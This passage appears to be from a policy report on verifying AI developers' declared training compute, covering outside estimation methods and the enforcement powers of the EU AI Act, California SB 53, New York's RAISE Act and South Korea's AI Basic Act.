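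Erben and colleagues propose benchmark inference, which estimates training compute from a model's benchmark scores, for spot checks on models that appear to be clearly below the threshold. It could also point to an undeclared run if a company that had notified nobody released a model with scores near the frontier. In either case, the scores would not be enough for a finding of non-compliance, since an unusually efficient developer could reach them with compute below the threshold.

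### Independent estimates and shrinking disclosure

Epoch AI publishes compute figures for thousands of models, using whatever method the available information allows. Where possible, it counts operations from the model's size and training data, because hardware-based estimates usually require a guess at utilisation. Epoch AI labels each record by its 90% range:

| Label | Range around the estimate | Lowest estimate with a range entirely above 10^25 FLOP |
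|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 10^26 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

Even Epoch AI's most precise confidence label, which allows for a factor of three either way, is too broad to settle a case near the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The simple formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so the range would run from 3.2 × 10^24 to 2.9 × 10^25. Epoch AI's example of a speculative estimate is OpenAI's GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A factor of 31 either way would extend that range from well below the EU threshold to well above the 10^26 used elsewhere.

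By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It described its estimates for only nine of them as high-precision. It thought another 22 models were below the threshold but could not confidently rule them out. Outside estimates can therefore help a regulator decide which companies to question, but they cannot reliably establish which ones have broken the law.

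Developers have also become less open. Wan and colleagues score companies out of 100 for transparency, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Some of the fall may come from new scoring criteria and newly added companies, such as xAI, which scored 14. But companies scored in both years also did worse. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37. AI21 Labs disclosed its compute and energy figures in 2024 but disclosed neither in 2025.

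According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, data sizes and training times for several of their largest models. The lack of these figures hinders outside estimates of training compute more than unregistered chips do. Without the figures, outsiders have to rely on benchmark scores and guesses about hardware, and their error can grow from a factor of three to a factor of 31.

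The number of models will make the work even harder. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. The median for models above 10^26 FLOP is 81. A small team could investigate the ten to twenty models that Erben and colleagues want thresholds to identify, but would struggle to examine 165 as carefully.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

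Employees can provide evidence that satellites and electricity meters cannot, such as the real token count or logs from chips the company left off its list. A large training run involves many people, and some of them will know roughly how much compute it took. Whistleblowing is therefore one of the few checks that could expose a false but internally consistent account of a declared run, and it could also reveal a run the company never declared.

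Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear. If only a few loyal employees know about a violation, it may never be reported. No one has measured how often employees would come forward about training compute, so an absence of reports is almost no evidence of compliance.

Protection can make employees more likely to report violations. Erben and colleagues recommend anonymous channels and safeguards against retaliation for staff at both cloud companies and AI developers. The EU's general whistleblower protections already cover people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has a channel for their reports. These protections help much less when an employee is in a country whose government does not want the information to come out. Someone who helped to obtain or install diverted chips may also fear prosecution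 for an export offence.

Baker and colleagues add two related sources of evidence. Inspectors could interview staff separately and look for inconsistencies, though how well this works depends on how well the staff can lie. Intelligence agencies could gather evidence without the developer's cooperation, but other parties would find that evidence hard to verify, as with the American official's unexplained claim about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips.

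### What each source can do, and what combining them adds

| Evidence | Who holds it | Error or limit | Checking a declared run | Finding an undeclared run | If chips are unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two estimates | The developer | Honest estimates can differ twofold | Finds mistakes, not consistent fraud | No use | Works only on what the developer reports |
| Electricity | Utilities, landlords or whoever owns the meter | At least threefold, from utilisation | Rough check | Useful at known sites | Unaffected |
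| Cloud and customer records | Cloud companies | Upper limit only | Strong if complete | Useful for known providers | Often missing |
| Cluster maps | Researchers, permit offices and satellite companies | Power within 1.4 times in 80% of cases; compute less certain | Weak, as the user may be unknown | Useful for large sites | The site stays visible, but the chip type is harder to infer |
| Benchmark scores | Anyone with access to the model | 2.2 times on average; worse for newer models | Rough check | Can flag a released model | Unaffected |
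| Independent estimates | Researchers such as Epoch AI | 3 to 31 times | Depends on disclosure | Can flag a released model | Mostly unaffected if the token count is public |
| Whistleblowers | Employees | Unmeasured | Possibly decisive | Possibly decisive | Unaffected |

Combining estimates makes them more precise only if their errors are independent. If four independent estimates each have a 90% range of a factor of three, the range of their average is a factor of about 1.7. It would take 18 of them to match the 30% margin that the Commission allows developers. Real sources also share some of their errors. For example, estimates from electricity and cloud records both depend on an assumption about utilisation, so a wrong guess would distort both in the same direction. Whether a model close to the threshold exceeds it will probably stay uncertain however many outside sources a regulator consults.

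Evidence the developer does not control is useful mainly because a false declaration has to agree with it. Baker and colleagues believe that several largely independent layers of verification could eventually give governments confidence in each other's compliance. They expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until research advances, so evidence from people is the most readily available for now.

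Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP on 3,000 H100s. The model's benchmark scores suggest 2 × 10^25 FLOP, five times as much, though unusually good data might explain the gap. A local permit shows that the developer's site has about 22 megawatts for computing, enough for about 15,000 H100s, though the other 12,000 might be answering customers' queries. Either finding alone could be innocent, but together they would give the regulator good grounds to demand the training logs.

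## What can the European Union do when it doubts a declared figure?

The European Commission can require a developer to hand over its training logs, and can fine it for refusing or giving false answers. It can also place a model in the systemic-risk class without knowing its exact training compute. But it can demand information about general-purpose models only from the developer, not from chip sellers or cloud companies, whose records would help to show whether the developer's account is complete.

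Developers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

### When a developer has to notify

Article 52 of the AI Act (Commission's online text as at 27 July 2026) gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model passes 10^25 FLOP or after "it becomes known" that the model will.

The Commission interprets "known" broadly. In its guidelines, it expects a developer to estimate the total before the main pre-training run starts, and to notify the Commission if it can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to reach the threshold. The reason, according to Recital 112, is that developers plan large runs and allocate the computing in advance. A developer that books 4,000 H100s for 100 days and expects 40% utilisation is planning a run of about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so its two-week notification period begins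 when it makes that plan. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute, even after release, and notify the Commission if the total looks likely to cross the threshold.

A developer buying chips through intermediaries may not know how many will arrive, but that is a weak excuse for a late notification. It still knows how big a model it plans to train and on how much data, and the architecture-based estimate requires only those two figures.

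The notification has to describe how the developer estimated the compute and state it to two significant figures, though the second digit means little given the 30% margin. The European Commission does not ask for a list of chips in its guidelines, though Erben and colleagues had recommended one. A developer with diverted chips could therefore submit a correct notification without mentioning its hardware.

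A more serious gap is that developers below the threshold don't have to notify the Commission, even though the figures just under the threshold are the ones most worth checking. If a developer estimates its compute at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission will see the calculation only if it asks.

### What the developer has to write down

Under Article 53, developers must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) lists what this documentation should contain, including training compute, training time and energy consumption. The annex requires developers to document where the training data came from but does not mention where the hardware came from.

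A developer that does not know its energy use may estimate it from its compute, in which case the energy figure cannot be used to check the compute figure.

Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025) covers the documentation duties in Annex XI that apply to all general-purpose models. Developers that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance another way, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information.

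Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duty, so a developer that declares a figure just below the threshold for its open-source model need not keep the documents that would help the Commission check that figure. Under the guidelines, developers should record the assumptions behind their estimates, but these guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

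The Commission could make the figures easier to compare. Article 53(5) lets it adopt binding rules, called delegated acts, on how developers measure and calculate compute and energy. For example, it could require both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate. Its July 2025 guidelines let developers choose any method. The Commission's web page for Article 53, which gives the text as at July 2026, links only to those guidelines, so the Commission had probably not used this power by then.

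### The one-third default

The guidelines do have a rule for one kind of missing figure. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. But the company may have no way of knowing what the original figure was. If it cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a default limit:

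- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) if the original is a model with systemic risk
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) if it is not

Each default is a third of the threshold for the original model's class, so it is usually stricter than the limit the company would have if it knew the real figure, which gives the company a good reason to find out. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP modifying a systemic-risk model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If it knows the original figure, its limit is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and it has no new duties. If it doesn't, its limit is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so it has to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

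When the original model's training compute is unknown, the limit is a hundred times lower if that model is not in the systemic-risk class. DeepSeek published the parameter and token counts for V4-Pro, so a company modifying it can estimate the original compute at about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and use a limit of 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Without those counts, the limit would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if V4-Pro were treated as outside the systemic-risk class.

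The guidelines have no such default for the original developer. If its chip records are incomplete, it does not have to assume that the undocumented chips ran all year or at high utilisation. It uses its own best judgement, so missing records may work in its favour.

### Demanding the records

If the Commission doubts a figure, Article 91 lets it request the technical documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. This probably covers chip lists, training logs, token counts and any cloud bills the developer has kept. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines.

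Suppose again that a developer declares 4 × 10^24 FLOP on 3,000 H100s, but its site has enough power for about 15,000. The Commission could ask the developer how it used the power for the other 12,000. It could not use Article 91 to ask the landlord, the chip seller or a cloud company the same question. They might answer voluntarily, but a supplier involved in diversion would have a strong reason to refuse.

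If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. Under the Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, including access beyond what the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did.

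With the weights, evaluators could count the parameters. They might also be able to identify the type of chip, because Will DePue's method for detecting Blackwell chips works from the weights alone. DePue could test it only on models with published weights, but the Commission could try it on closed models. Evaluators could not determine the chip-hours or the token count from the weights, however, and the machines that host a model may be separate from the cluster that trained it. The logs would be more useful than an evaluation in a dispute about compute.

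The Commission can also carry out inspections, but this power doesn't cover the duties of model developers. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets the AI Office enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. These powers apply to certain AI systems (products such as chatbots), including those a company builds on its own model.

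Officials on a visit about a chatbot might still find training records. The amendment limits the use of what they collect to the purposes of the AI Act as a whole, so they could perhaps use those records in a case about the model. Nobody has tested this. Since most data centres are outside Europe, officials will often be unable to inspect the training cluster itself.

### Classifying a model without settling the count

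A model can enter the systemic-risk class in three ways, according to the guidelines, and they require different amounts of proof about compute.

| Route | What it depends on | When the duties begin | Fine for failing to notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer notifies | The developer's own estimate | When the model meets the threshold | None if the notice is on time |
| Designation of a model that the developer failed to notify | Evidence that the developer should have notified | When the model met the threshold, even if that was long before | Possible |
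| Designation under Annex XIII | An overall judgement that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models | When the Commission informs the developer | None |

Annex XIII is the most useful route when the compute is uncertain. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces its criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, benchmark results and the number of users. The criteria also include compute, which the Commission can measure in FLOP or infer from "a combination of other variables", such as the estimated cost, time and energy of training.

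None of these substitutes requires the Commission to know where the chips came from. But they aren't fully independent of each other, because all three are related to chip-hours. The cluster's rental cost is chip-hours multiplied by a price, energy is chip-hours multiplied by power, and chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by training time. Someone with all three figures could estimate the chip-hours fairly well but would still have to guess the utilisation.

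Under Annex XIII, the Commission doesn't have to prove a particular compute figure. It can supplement an uncertain figure with benchmark results, or rely on the model's reach. The annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once a developer has made a model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That presumption should work better for models that customers use through an account than for weights that anyone can download.

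The disadvantage of a designation under Annex XIII is that it isn't retroactive. Suppose a developer under-reports its compute and the Commission designates the model a year later. If the Commission can prove that the model crossed the threshold, the developer has been in breach for a year and may be fined. If it can't, and uses Annex XIII instead, the duties begin with the decision and the developer has avoided them for a year. A developer therefore risks less by under-reporting its compute when the evidence about it is weak.

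Annex XIII may also fail for a model that is over the threshold but not especially capable, because the Commission compares models with the most advanced ones, and that standard rises over time. By late 2026, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could be well behind the frontier.

A developer with diverted chips and a mediocre model might do better to notify honestly than to declare a false figure. Article 52 lets it argue, with its notification, that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission advises developers to support this argument with benchmark results, parameter counts and details of the training data, and does not mention hardware. Developers can't rely on safeguards for this argument, and the duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can withdraw its acceptance if the developer's information proves substantially incomplete, incorrect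 or misleading.

The Commission can start a designation itself or act on an alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Under rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, an alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel. Under Recital 113, these alerts supplement the AI Office's own monitoring.

### Who has to prove what

The guidelines explicitly require the developer of a model above 10^25 FLOP to prove that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, but they do not require a developer to prove that its model is below the threshold. The Commission can fine a developer under Article 101 only if it finds that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, so it needs evidence of both the breach and the fault.

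Missing chip records therefore mostly help the developer. The presumption of systemic risk is powerful, but it applies only once someone has established how much compute the training used, which is the hardest part.

Whether a developer was negligent would depend on how it made its estimate. If it followed a reasonable method and wrote down its assumptions, it would have a good defence even if the true figure was slightly above 10^25. A developer that left out chips because they had no invoices would not have that defence, since it knew those chips had run.

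The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the rules, ignoring a request for information, giving false or incomplete answers and denying access to the model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such reduction.

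It is less clear how the Commission could keep pressing a developer that won't answer. The July 2026 amendments authorise daily penalties for companies that ignore formal requests about AI systems. For models, Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in passing but sets no rate and does not expressly authorise them. No article treats silence as proof that a model crossed the threshold. A developer facing a serious export case might choose to pay a fine rather than answer.

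The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, but it needs initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A doubtful compute figure alone is unlikely to meet these conditions.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It must also provide the documents mentioned in the findings, though it can redact confidential material. These requirements make secret intelligence difficult to use. An unexplained claim, like the American official's about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips, might justify a request for information but would be poor support for a fine.

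The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the breach if the breach was continuing. Each step in an investigation restarts the five years, normally up to a limit of ten. The Commission could therefore still impose a fine if a former employee came forward with the real logs several years after training.

### Can a developer refuse because the answer would incriminate it?

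Under EU law, companies have only a limited right to avoid incriminating themselves. The leading judgment is *Orkem v Commission* (case 374/87, 1989), in which a French chemicals company challenged the Commission's questions in a cartel investigation. The Court of Justice held that the Commission can compel a company to supply facts and documents, even if they help to prove a breach, but not to give answers that would amount to admitting a breach the Commission has to prove.

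Under that test, a developer would have to say how many H100s it used and for how long, and hand over existing logs. It could decline to say whether it had deliberately hidden a model from the Commission. Almost every input to the hardware formula is the kind of fact a company must supply under *Orkem*.

Developers with diverted chips worry instead that their answer might incriminate them under American export law. *Orkem* probably doesn't help them much, because it protects a company from having to admit the breach that the Commission is investigating, and the Commission doesn't have to prove an export offence to apply the AI Act. But the Court in that case was not considering the risk of prosecution in another country, so the question remains open.

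Individuals have stronger protection than companies. In *DB v Consob* (C-481/19, 2021), Italy's securities regulator had penalised a man for refusing to answer its questions about insider dealing. The Court held that the right to silence protects people from penalties for withholding answers that could establish their liability for a criminal offence, or for one with administrative penalties of a criminal kind. It declined to apply the weaker rule for companies to individuals.

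An engineer who helped to obtain smuggled chips could be in that position. But requests under Article 91 and the fines both go to the developer, and the company itself could rarely rely on *Consob* to refuse. The ruling would matter more if officials could question a developer's staff about its models, but the new inspection power covers only AI systems.

Neither judgment concerned the AI Act, and the Commission's procedural regulation has no clause on self-incrimination. A court would most likely require a developer to disclose the number, type and running time of its chips.

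If the developer refuses to name its suppliers, it may have a better argument than self-incrimination. Article 91 covers only information necessary to assess compliance, and the compute formula can be applied without knowing who sold the chips. The Commission could reply that it needs the names to check the number of chips, but Article 91 gives it no power to make those suppliers answer.

It might be sensible for the Commission not to ask for supplier names in its first request. A developer that can describe its cluster without identifying the sellers has less reason to lie about the cluster's size. Disclosure would still carry some risk, because having certain chips in certain countries raises suspicion regardless of who sold them. The Commission promises to keep what it receives confidential, but this does not give the developer immunity from prosecution elsewhere.

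### Developers outside the EU

The rules apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Under the guidelines, a developer can do this by offering the model through a cloud service, building it into a chatbot or uploading it for download. A Chinese developer that trains in Inner Mongolia and publishes the weights for Europeans to download therefore has the same duties as a French one.

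A developer that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline would cover DeepSeek's V3, which came out in December 2024, but not V4-Pro, which came out in April 2026.

A developer outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative there, but open-source models are exempt unless they have systemic risk. So if a foreign developer declares a figure just below 10^25 FLOP for its open-source model, the Commission may have nobody in the EU to contact about it.

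A developer can also rule out the use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company would have to account for the training compute even though someone else trained the model, possibly on chips of undisclosed origin. It could not use the one-third default, which applies only to modifications, so it would have to estimate the compute from whatever parameter and token counts the original developer had published.

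A fine may be difficult to collect from a developer with no offices or revenue in the EU. The Commission has more leverage when it threatens to restrict access to the market, at least over companies that sell a service to European customers. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while a legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents AI developers and 29 August was a Saturday.

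According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission asked these companies to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law.

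Training compute was not among the listed subjects, and no known EU action had addressed it by early December 2026. The summaries may help a little, because the architecture-based estimate uses the amount of training data as one of its two inputs.

The AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, a company can decline to answer a simple request. Article 91 does not provide for voluntary requests, so a developer that ignored one of these letters because of its title could be fined.

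Doubts about compute may also come up in private. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls informal compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers if dialogue isn't sufficient. The AI Office may therefore have questioned a developer's figure even though there is no public case.

According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The whistleblower tool seems the most promising for checking declared compute, because a developer's customers are unlikely to know how many chips it used.

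The AI Office has few people for this work. Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the Office should have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The July 2026 amendments gave the Office more AI systems to supervise. Even with 160 staff, it would have about one person for each of the 165 models that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

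## What do American and Korean laws do about measurement?

California and New York do not require developers to report their training compute. Each developer calculates for itself whether training a model took more than 10^26 operations, and if it concludes that the total did not exceed that, it has nothing to file. South Korea has official guidance on the calculation and a ministry that can investigate, but its fines are small and have not started. Congress is considering bills that would bring outside verifiers or government evaluators into AI companies, though they would mainly judge safety.

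| Question | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | South Korea, AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts? | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | The same | Any training-related computation, including data pre-processing (draft rule) |
| Is there an official method? | No | No, but a state office could set one | Yes, in non-binding guidelines |
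| Who receives the figure? | Nobody | Nobody, unless the office asks for it | Possibly the Ministry of Science and ICT, with the safety results |
| Who can check it? | The Attorney General, through a lawsuit | The Attorney General, through a lawsuit; the office, for its own filings | The ministry |
| What is the highest penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) |

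### California leaves the counting to developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot lower its count by switching to integer arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The Act has no formula, no margin of error and no rule for synthetic data.

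The lack of a rule for synthetic data could determine whether a large model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model entirely on private synthetic data from another model of the same size and keeps one sample in ten. If training takes 6 × 10^25 operations, generating the data takes another 2 × 10^26. Under the EU's rules, the total would be 2.6 × 10^26. In California, the developer could argue that generating data is not training, so its model is well below the threshold. A court might disagree, because the Act requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, but no court has considered the question.

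The Act is clearer about companies that modify someone else's model. A "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. A company that uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune another company's 2 × 10^26 model therefore seems to have no duties, and doesn't need to find out how much compute the original took.

When a frontier developer releases a model, it must publish a transparency report that gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also include summaries of their risk assessments. None of these requirements concerns compute, chips or energy. The only records the Act requires a developer to keep are the passages it redacts from published documents,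 which it must keep for five years, so a developer doesn't break the Act by failing to log its chips.

The vetoed SB 1047 would have given the state more information. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, developers would have submitted a statement of compliance to the Attorney General, who could also have demanded an unredacted auditor's report. The audit concerned safety duties, but it would have given an auditor access to the company.

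SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology, when it makes its annual recommendations on the definitions, to consider how far they are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The Department must also aim for definitions that are simple and that a developer can apply before training starts. A compute threshold is easy to apply before training, since developers plan their runs in advance, but hard for outsiders to verify if they don't have a full list of the chips. The Department can only recommend a change, and the Legislature would have to pass it.

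Whistleblowers could fill some of the gap, but the Act's own protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the cluster and knows the chip-hours may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

### Does California's ban on false statements cover compute?

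The Act probably does not prohibit a developer from misstating a compute figure alone. It forbids a frontier developer to say anything materially false or misleading about the catastrophic risks its frontier models pose or its handling of those risks. A large frontier developer also must not mislead people about its compliance with its own safety framework.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations but publishes a figure of 8 × 10^25. The Attorney General would have to persuade a court that an operation count is a statement about catastrophic risk. That would be easier if the developer had also said the model was too small to be dangerous. Even then, the ban covers only statements about frontier models, so the Attorney General would first have to prove that the true figure was above 10^26. The ban therefore does little to help establish the fact in dispute.

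The ban also exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists this exemption among the late changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

A developer that hides its compute faces more legal risk for the documents it fails to publish. The penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), covers failure to publish a required document and has no good-faith exemption for that failure. It also doesn't require the state to prove intent or negligence, whereas the European Commission must prove one or the other before imposing a fine. A large developer that honestly miscounted its compute could therefore be liable for a missing transparency report, though the size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation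 is.

The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue just above $500 million. The EU maximum for the same company would be at least €15 million. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but the penalty section applies only to large ones. A company with revenue of $400 million that concealed a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would face no civil penalty under that section.

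### New York's disclosure statement

New York amended its law in March, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The amended law copies California's definition of a frontier model, its transparency report and its ban on false statements almost word for word, so it has the same problems. Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment did not make the compute count more specific.

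It did remove two other tests. The National Law Review described the earlier version as covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as models distilled from larger ones. Without the cost test, nobody has to put a price on chips that may have passed through several resellers. Removing the distillation test means that only the compute used to train a small model itself counts toward the threshold. If a developer distilled a 3 × 10^26 model using 3% as much compute, the share DistilBERT needed, the new model would count as 9 × 10^24, far below the threshold.

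The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, so a developer now risks $1 million the first time it breaks the law and $3 million each time after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. As in California, these penalties apply only to large developers.

New York goes further than California by creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law. From January 2027, a large developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with this office. The statement must list the developer's name, addresses, contacts and main owners. For a privately held company, the main owners are everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or held one in the previous five years. A developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner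 if something important changes.

The list does not include compute, but the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office". The office can make rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could probably use these powers to require a compute figure, the method used to calculate it and perhaps a list of chips. If it did, a developer that reported a false figure would owe $1,000 for each day it failed to correct the figure, or $365,000 a year. The office can impose that penalty after a hearing, without suing.

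This is the best opportunity for measurement in the state laws, but it is much better suited to checking developers that admit to being above the threshold than those that don't. A developer that estimates its model's training compute at 9 × 10^25 operations does not have to file a statement. The office might try to make such developers explain their figures, but they could reply that the law applies only to frontier models and that they don't have one. It is also unclear who is subject to the daily penalty for failing to file. The penalty applies to anyone operating a "large frontier model", a term the law doesn't define, although it does define a frontier model and a large frontier developer.

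Under the New York law, the office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, so outsiders could notice a missing name, which they can't do under California's law. But Morrison Foerster points out that the New York law has no whistleblower protections, so employees who know the real figure may have less reason to come forward than in California.

### South Korea has a method but weak penalties

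The Ministry of Science and ICT has done more than either state to explain the calculation. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025) describes non-binding draft guidelines on when a developer should assess its cumulative compute, what to include and how to calculate it. The guidelines also cover the evidence a developer should provide when it submits its safety results.

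In August 2026, the ministry was consulting on a draft notice. BSA quotes the draft as counting "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning". A developer could exclude computation that made "no substantial contribution" to the model's capabilities. BSA objects that the draft does not define a substantial contribution, and the objection seems fair. The exclusion would presumably cover computation spent on failed experiments, but it is unclear whether it would cover generating synthetic data that is later discarded. The EU explicitly counts discarded samples, so a developer with a large synthetic dataset could have different totals under the EU and Korean rules.

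The draft is also stricter than California's law toward companies that modify other developers' models. A company that makes a "substantial modification" that brings a model within the law takes on all the safety duties. If a company adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP to a base model trained with 9.6 × 10^25, the total is 1.01 × 10^26, just over the 10^26 threshold, but the company can know this only if it has an accurate figure for the base model. If the base model's developer left some chips out of its count, the company's total will also be too low. BSA would limit the company's duties to the risks from its own changes. That would be fairer to the company, but it wouldn't establish whether the combined total had crossed the threshold.

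BSA also says that the draft leaves unclear whether the duties apply to models or to finished AI systems. This could affect the compute count, since a system may combine several models and the ministry would have to decide whether to add their compute together. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* misstates the threshold as a number of operations "per second", the same mistake WilmerHale made about the EU.

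The ministry can investigate suspected breaches. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* mentions a fact-finding power, and BSA's 2025 submission on the draft decree, *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 시행령(안)에 관한 의견서*, objects to investigations and on-site inspections. The Asia Business Daily reported that, under the draft, the ministry could skip an investigation if it already had enough evidence or if a complainant was acting for personal gain. The personal-gain exception might cover a rival's complaint about undeclared compute even if the complaint was accurate.

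Foreign developers without a Korean office may have to appoint a local representative, according to the International Trade Administration. That would give the ministry someone to question, but inspecting a training cluster in another country would still be difficult.

Korea's maximum fine of 30 million won is about a fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation. Bae, Kim & Lee list three grounds for it: failing to give users required notices, failing to appoint a representative and ignoring a corrective order. An incorrect compute figure is not among them, so the regulator would probably investigate, order the developer to comply and then fine it if it ignored the order. The grace period postpones any fine until at least January 2027.

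In 2025, the ministry believed that no model anywhere had reached 10^26 FLOP, the Asia Business Daily reported. The ministry must have relied on public information, because the law was not yet in force and developers had no duty to report their figures to it. It expected models above the threshold to appear soon.

Some Korean critics consider the compute count irrelevant. At a policy forum in June 2026, reported by DigitalToday, a speaker named Jeong argued that controls should depend on a model's ability to carry out attacks. DigitalToday also notes that Article 32 only requires developers to submit their risk-management results, and doesn't require an independent evaluator to certify them. A developer above the threshold therefore supplies both the compute figure and the safety assessment.

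### The 2023 order asked about clusters as well

President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on large models and, separately, on large computing clusters. Companies had to disclose where each cluster was and how much computing power it had. The government could therefore have compared a developer's report on a model with the report on the machines, which a different company might have filed.

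The order's two reporting thresholds were not well matched. A cluster at the reporting line of 10^20 operations a second could reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or 29 days at 40% utilisation. A cluster half that size needed no report but could reach 10^26 in 58 days at 40% utilisation. Cluster reports would also have omitted diverted chips if their owners concealed them. Still, no American law now in force has an equivalent duty to report clusters, and the order's combination of model and hardware reports was better designed to catch a false figure than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

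### Would the federal bills make the figure easier to check?

The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Like the state laws, it includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but has no formula in its definition. It adds two classes based on money over the previous three years:

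- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

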